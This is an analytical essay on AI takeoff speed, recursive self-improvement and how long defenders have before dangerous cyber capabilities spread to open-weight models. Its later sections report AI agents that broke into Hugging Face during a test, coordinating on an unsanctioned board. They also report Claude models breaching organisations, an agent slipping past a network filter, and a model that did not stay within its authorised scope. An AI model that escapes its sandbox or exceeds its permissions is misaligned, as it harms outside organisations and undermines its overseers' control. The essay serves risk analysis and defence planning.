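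The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: new methods (such as large language models), products built on them (such as an AI code editor), early adoption by users (such as people who make simple apps with the editor), and wider adaptation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Because benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, society has many chances to intervene, and "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They think this holds even if AI improves itself, because the limits are outside the AI and a better design will not remove them. They concede in a footnote that self-improving AI would make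 it more likely that they are wrong.

In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters, while the pair had looked at the most conservative. Hospitals and courts were slow to use the statistical prediction tools of the 2010s because these needed committees, contracts and training, but people can use chatbots without any of that. AI Futures cited one survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also pointed to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

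Narayanan and Kapoor reject this picture of rapid adoption. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, probably because the surveys asked about different things.

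Answering that question would not resolve the disagreement, because AI Futures' main argument concerns adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Few regulations stop an AI company from using its newest model for its own research the day it is ready. If that research accelerates AI progress, adoption in hospitals has little effect on the pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on economic growth, since growth needs the slow adopters as well as the fast ones. AI Futures has the better case on danger, because one reckless company or criminal group can be enough to cause harm. Slow diffusion also puts defenders at a disadvantage. A criminal can use a new model as soon as he has access to it, but a hospital that wants AI to find and repair its software flaws has to go through all the stages that Narayanan describes. The barriers that hold back growth therefore also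 lengthen the lead time L.

### What the current figures can show

AI progress can be measured at several points between capability and economic output. The measure closest to capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mostly for software tasks and usually at a 50% success rate. The measure furthest from capability is world output. The figures below have different dates, and those on AI use at work are already old by the field's standards.

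| Measure | Reading | Source | Bearing on the time left for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023); at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated in 2026) | METR | Shows that AI can do much longer tasks, but not whether it can carry out a particular attack |
| Growth of the horizon | About 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024 | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Indicates how long a window might be once it opens, but not when it opens |
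| ChatGPT users | 100 million after about two months; about 200 million a year later | Narayanan and Kapoor | Shows how many people can reach a capability, but not what they do with it |
| Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models | Under 1% of users on any given day, almost a year after release | Narayanan and Kapoor | Shows how slowly most people adapt, but misses the few heavy users |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 0.5–3.5% in August 2024, although 40% of adults had used it | Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay | Shows how deep adoption was, including among people who would have to run defences |
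| Effect on US labour productivity | 0.125–0.875 percentage points | The same essay, from the same survey | Shows economic benefit, and could be small while danger is high |
| World output | About 3% growth a year | Davidson | Would confirm a boom, but cannot rule out a threat |

The rows on use and productivity show why adoption figures are easy to misread. The same survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI and that it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Someone who heard only the first figure would think the economy was well on its way to transformation, while someone who heard only the second would think little had happened. Figures for the share of businesses that use AI are also easy to misread, since a firm where one employee drafts emails in a chatbot may count the same as a firm that has automated a department.

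Company revenue is a better guide to how much people value AI, and it is available sooner than output statistics. Christiano expected revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, so a smooth curve like that would support his view of progress. Yudkowsky objected that competing companies can earn far less than the value they create. Revenue also leaves out an AI company's internal use of its models, and it counts a fraudster's subscription the same way as a student's. The profits of firms that use AI are an even later signal. Under the J-curve, these profits should be disappointing at first, so weak profits could mean either that the technology is useless or that firms are still learning to use it.

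Capability measures avoid these delays but have other problems. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. The estimated pace also depends on the start date. When METR released the current version of its measurements in January 2026, it found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 but every 131 days since 2023, or roughly 17-fold and 7-fold a year. Horizons calculated from a different benchmark, WeirdML, doubled about every five months but were almost four times as long as METR's. The pace of growth therefore looks more reliable than the length of the horizons, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into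 one Capabilities Index, which depends less on any single set of tasks. But a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed change in what a model can do, so a government cannot use a ten-point rise to predict when a given attack will become possible.

The doubling times give a rough estimate of how long people would have to prepare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that they get a usable warning when models reach a quarter of the dangerous level, and that the models' level rises in step with their time horizon. People would then have two doublings to prepare, which is about six months at the 89-day pace, nearly nine months at the 131-day pace, and about fifteen months at the pre-2024 pace of threefold growth a year. A real threat might depend on a skill that improves faster or slower than the time horizon, so these are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They also assume that somebody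 measures each model when it is released. METR warns that it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release, or skip the model, because its capacity is limited. At the 89-day pace, a three-month delay would use up half the preparation time.

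## How long might a continuous takeoff last?

The preparation times just given hold only if AI keeps improving at a constant pace. But progress may speed up, because AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and improve training methods. Better models speed up this research, which produces the next models sooner.

How much this shortens a takeoff depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose capability has to double five times, and the first doubling takes 12 months:

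| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | The five doublings, in months | Total | Time left after the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | 36 months |
| 70% | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 33 months | 13 months |
| 50% | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | 23 months | 5 months |

Nobody could tell these paths apart during the first year. On the fastest one, the first two of the five doublings take up more than three-quarters of the time.

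### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to quantify this feedback. It defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson thought AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently by the end of this period if it wanted to.

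He estimated the length by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how many times more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) it takes to train the AI at the end point than the AI at the start. His best guess was 10,000 times, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. The evidence was weak and mixed. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the brains of more and less able people differ little in size, which suggests a short distance. But GPT-4 took about 100 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and that improvement looks smaller than going from AI that can do a fifth of all jobs to AI that can do all of them, which suggests a longer one.

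In the model, speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run. Effective compute grows when algorithms improve, chips deliver more calculations per dollar, or companies spend more. In a simple version where people do all the research, it grows about threefold a year and the takeoff lasts 8 years. In a version that models human investment more carefully and includes more bottlenecks, the takeoff lasts 12 years. If AI also takes over a growing share of research and the wider economy, that falls to 5 years.

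Davidson then ran the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff lasted just under 3 years, and the middle 80% of runs lasted between 10 months and 12½ years. The median is below 5 years partly because the distance cannot be long if human-level AI is easy to build. If human-level AI needs only 1,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far, the distance cannot be 10,000 times. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

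After adjusting for what the model left out, his own median estimate for the length of takeoff was 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 4 months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. Even if progress had no discontinuities, he thought there was about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year.

The biggest question in the model is how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Davidson used a standard economic formula for this and set its main parameter (ρ) to −0.5, a value taken from similar cases in the economy. At that setting, if AI does half of the research tasks and people do the other half as before, unlimited AI labour multiplies research output by at most 4. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100. The largest gains therefore come late, when few tasks still need people.

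Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do every cognitive task. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows why. If 20,000 researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose it takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time human-level AI arrives, because the easy ideas have already been found. A tenth of the computing power that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would complete the doubling within about a month. The calculation makes the strong assumption that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without duplicating each other's work or queuing for chips.

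Some of the inputs to Davidson's estimate soon looked outdated. He guessed that investors would start pouring money into AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered far too late in 2023. His figure for how fast AI would progress without AI's help also looks too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together these make effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes about three and a half years with no acceleration, and less than two if progress runs twice as fast. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly once the largest training run used a big share of the world's chips, so the current pace may not last.

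### What keeps the acceleration going, and what stops it

In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors modelled what happens once AI can do research as well as people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from Forethought, sets out the central equation. If A is the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips stays fixed, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, and

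dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and less than 1 if they get in each other's way. The parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and each doubling then takes 2^(−(λ − β)) times as long as the one before.

With λ − β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, which gives the 33-month path above. λ − β would have to be 1 for each doubling to take half as long as the last, which is impossible in the model because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI in it only becomes cheaper to run, never smarter.

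Like the earlier formula for world output, this one reaches infinity at a fixed date. The essay points out that this requires the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, to approach zero. In practice, each new model takes time to train and test. Suppose each doubling needs one generation and no generation can take less than 3 months. The 23-month path then takes 27 months, and ten doublings take 42 months instead of just under 24. A minimum generation time therefore lengthens a short takeoff only a little, but has a larger effect on how far AI surpasses human ability in the following year or two.

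Cunningham and colleagues describe other reasons the acceleration could be temporary. AI may improve only some of the algorithms. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. And some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so progress would be delayed until more chips were available.

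They also expect acceleration to be more likely in work that a computer can easily check, such as software and mathematics. A takeoff might therefore leave much less time to prepare against software attacks than against threats that depend on slower, messier work.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training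 compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

The headline figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the argument. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

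A policy report from the think tank IFP noted that Epoch's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, while Anthropic's showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models. The blogger thezvi offers a likely explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Judging by public models alone, Mythos could still be a single step up from an otherwise unchanged trend. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released, and METR saw three that had finished training between July and October. If this explanation is right, anyone who relies on public benchmarks for a warning will get it late.

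Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports another explanation from critics, that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute that is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used 10% of its research compute in 2024 and that experiments used the rest. A company could therefore keep its training compute on the usual trend and still progress faster by running many more experiments.

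Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they were right, it is odd that progress only doubled. Either they overestimated the gain, or something other than their labour limits the pace of progress. Yet METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that judgement is redacted.

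### Is the feedback strong enough to run away?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain or the start of a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, give a way to tell the difference. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no more people or chips. Whether it does depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which is the product of three quantities:

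- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the authors use 1.
- how much research effort grows when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the least certain number.
- how many points AI gains when algorithms become more efficient. A 2.7-fold improvement adds about 6.5 points.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1, which requires each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

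A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. If its strength is 0.5, a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. More generally, if the numbers of people and chips keep growing at steady rates, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). The table applies the same method to smaller productivity gains, including the 1.4- to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

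| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 9-fold | 15% | 1 | no limit |

A loop strength of about 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace. If METR's finding is correct, the feedback is substantial, but the finding doesn't show that a takeoff would continue without more people and chips.

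Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as in the first row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate would need to rise less than twofold for the loop to sustain itself. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore depend on how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but METR's later finding casts doubt on this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a related argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

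Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is probably getting stronger. If productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, as Anthropic's newer survey figures suggest, and the two models are less than five index points apart, the gain was above 15% a point. This estimate is rough, because the size of that gap is not public and staff time is only one input to research, but the 9% figure may already be out of date.

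*Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told investors before its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could by default accelerate further.

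### Forecasts with different start and end points

Recent forecasts differ partly because they measure different periods. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. A simple METR model cited by IFP projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the present rate.

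| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, people only | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% | about 12 years | AI does not help with research |
| Davidson, best-guess inputs | same | same | about 5 years | AI automates more and more of research and the economy |
| Davidson, median of many runs | same | same | about 3 years | AI research may be easier to automate than other work |
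| Davidson, AI research tasks | AI could automate 20% of software and hardware research | AI could automate 100% of it | about 4 years | same model, counting only these tasks |
| Davidson, final stage | AI matches professionals at all cognitive tasks | AI far surpasses them | under 1 year | AI multiplies software research more than tenfold |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor | under 3 years (60% chance) | AI's recent gains in research continue |
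| METR model | 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | about 6 years | recent trends continue |
| Patel | November 2026 | superintelligence | about 3 to 4 years | AI gets good at research as it did at mathematics |
| thezvi | November 2026 | full recursive self-improvement | possibly under 1 year | a naive extrapolation of METR's finding |

The period in the last row ends roughly where Davidson's final stage begins, and each is forecast to last less than a year. Someone who accepted both forecasts would therefore expect superintelligence within about two years.

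Forecasters have been more cautious. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. If Anthropic had reached a nearly twofold speedup by October 2026, those odds now look low, but they still might not be wrong, because one company's score on well-specified tasks is weaker evidence than a change across the whole field.

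### Which windows to plan for

The time available to prepare defences may be much shorter than any of these takeoff lengths, because a usable warning may come well after the takeoff starts and a particular threat may become feasible long before it ends. In the five-doubling example, a warning after the second doubling leaves 36, 13 or 5 months before the takeoff ends, depending on how strongly progress accelerates.

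Windows of about three years, one year and six months are therefore reasonable cases for comparing defences, and the evidence from 2026 does not rule out any of them. The three-year window requires the feedback to stay weak or bottlenecks to limit it, while the six-month window requires the feedback to become much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The window could be even shorter, since Davidson gave a 10% chance that the whole takeoff would last less than four months. A defence that takes two years to build would be ready in time only in the three-year case, unless work on it started before the warning.

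## How long does a dangerous capability stay in few hands?

A company that trains a dangerous model usually doesn't want to attack anyone with it. If the threat comes from criminals or terrorists, the window W lasts until they can get a model that is good enough, which may be months after the first one exists. Helen Toner calls the time this leaves for preparation an *adaptation buffer*. It runs from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability at the frontier until that capability is widely available.

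Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the premise that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but matching a given level of capability quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. Better algorithms are one reason. If they cut the computing power needed to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues report, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million two years later and under $4 million after three, even if chips got no cheaper.

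A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Stopping everyone from getting AI help making smallpox is much harder, because it means policing a fixed level of capability that more people can afford each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch large uranium stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

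Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building in safeguards. She is open to using all three to gain time but objects to relying on them indefinitely, because the controls would have to become more invasive each year while becoming less effective.

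### What the buffer consists of

The buffer has two parts:

B = F + S

F is the time from a clear forecast of the capability to the first model that has it, and S is the time from that model until the capability is widely available. Toner's first way to lengthen the buffer, better forecasting, increases F. AI companies' trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons are an example of such forecasting. When OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. Her second way, delaying the spread of a capability, increases S, and she supports limited efforts to do this.

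If a defence takes a year to build and S is five months, the forecast must come at least seven months before the first dangerous model.

Toner doubts the buffer will be enough if AI advances very quickly. If several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and the possible loss of control of superintelligent AI all arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave too little time. For example, someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case S would be close to zero.

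She also doesn't apply the argument to AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools reaching bad actors but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Another possible reason is that S measures how long a capability takes to spread from its developer to someone who would misuse it. If the AI itself is the danger, the capability doesn't have to spread to anyone else, so only F is left in the formula.

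An incident in July 2026 showed that this can happen on a small scale. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is very different from seeking power. But the attack did not depend on any model being leaked or put on sale. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

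Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

### How far open-weight models trail

For misuse by outsiders, S is easiest to measure with open-weight models. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer can never withdraw it. Epoch AI has measured how far these models trail the best closed models in general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the lag in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the same lag using a version of Epoch's index built from cyber benchmarks.

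| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | best open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general capability | best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, cyber | open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
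| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 | 6 to 7 months |

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, and if the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

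The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that AI companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Both would make the true lag longer.

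In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert. At every level, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier.

The other kind was a simulated network for the model to attack from beginning to end. The main example has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks and couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or just the ability to keep following a long plan.

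The cost of running the models had fallen too. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months later. On the tasks that both could solve every time, it cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large advances in hacking that it saw in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At first there was little sign of open models catching up. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

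GLM-5.3 came much closer to matching Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that it can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In one test against the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference that small could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, the success rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos Preview.

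Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability took about five months to go from a restricted announcement in April to a model anyone could download in September. Barry's estimate is a month or two longer, but it covers many benchmarks rather than two models on one skill.

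Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same harder test. So the buffer for this capability ended because one company caught up and then published its model. An average score across open models would not have shown this.

These lags also measure how long ago frontier models were as capable as open models are now. Open models may take a different amount of time to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older on one general index, while the best closed model scored nine points higher. If private models are now speeding up AI companies' research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the leaders could pull further ahead and S could grow.

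### From a benchmark to an attack

Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 still has to carry out an attack. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness as well as build an exploit for it, and that the cyber benchmarks it collected mostly measure exploit building. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A large model also needs expensive hardware. This obstacle may not last long, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

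Harm might also come sooner than the benchmarks suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would. And attackers don't have to wait for the latest open model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

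The benchmark lag therefore roughly indicates when a capable attacker could start trying, but the first serious damage may come earlier or much later. None of these figures covers biology. AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities, and a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials and laboratory skill.

In the earlier example, at the recent pace of progress, a usable warning came about six months before the dangerous level. If the capability then took another four to seven months to spread, defenders would have 10 to 13 months in total. A defence that takes a year to build might just be ready in time, if its builders started at the warning and nobody stole the model.

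### Restricted release and theft

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the about five months before Fasano and colleagues judged that comparable models had arrived. The restriction gave defenders at most five extra months, and some of that delay would have happened anyway, because an ordinary release would have had safeguards that kept out at least some attackers. OpenAI also put GPT-5.5, the other model behind April's advances, on general sale that month. Attackers who could get past its safeguards would not have needed Mythos for anything that GPT-5.5 could do.

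OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra differently. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model would reach its "critical" level of cyber capability. The rollout began just under four weeks later, on 3 September. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking ability. The staging delayed wider access to the model by days. It may restrict the full hacking ability for longer, but if open models stay four to seven months behind, an equivalent without effective safeguards would appear between January and April 2027.

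Even Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, giving it only to chosen security partners in August. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company was holding back the weights to complete safety work. By 29 September anyone could download them, so the delay lasted about six weeks at most. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques still defeated the model's safeguards in most of their tests.

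All of this assumes that nobody steals the model. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos or Astra would have the capability at once, and could remove the safeguards as easily as from an open model. Better security can stop theft from shortening the four to seven months, but it can't lengthen them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it manageable to patch an AI company's known software flaws, but hard to guard against disloyal staff without slowing everyone's work. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers, which is known as distillation. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) consider distillation profoundly difficult to stop, though distilling a model is presumably harder when few outsiders can use it.

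Restricting access also keeps out defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon, who had proposed a similar scheme in 2025, note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms at the leading edge of software. Hospitals, water utilities and ports, by contrast, have old systems and few security staff, and until now they have been fairly safe largely because skilled human attackers were scarce. Restriction also delays the benefits of new models and makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims about them.

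OpenAI has argued for wider access with graduated safeguards, but Ee and Kraprayoon think neither company has a concrete plan for the organisations that most need help. They compare a wasted buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for two years but did not vaccinate enough elderly people, and a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. On balance, restricting a model like Mythos for a few months seems justified because its partners maintain software that hospitals also run, but the case is weaker if the hospitals never install the fixes.

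### Pauses and pacing

The 2026 incidents also led AI companies to stop some of their own work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

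OpenAI announced another pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

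The completed pauses gained between two weeks and several weeks. If AI's time horizon doubles every 89 days, two weeks is about a sixth of the doubling time.

How much time a pause gains depends on the threat. If the threat is that OpenAI's own agents will break into other companies' systems, pausing those agents delays it for as long as the pause lasts. But a pause at OpenAI does little to delay criminals getting a capable open-weight model, because the date depends on companies like Z.ai. It could even leave defenders worse off, since they would wait longer for a better model while open-weight models caught up.

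Axios observed in August that Chinese companies were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued in 2025 that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race between governments for AI dominance.

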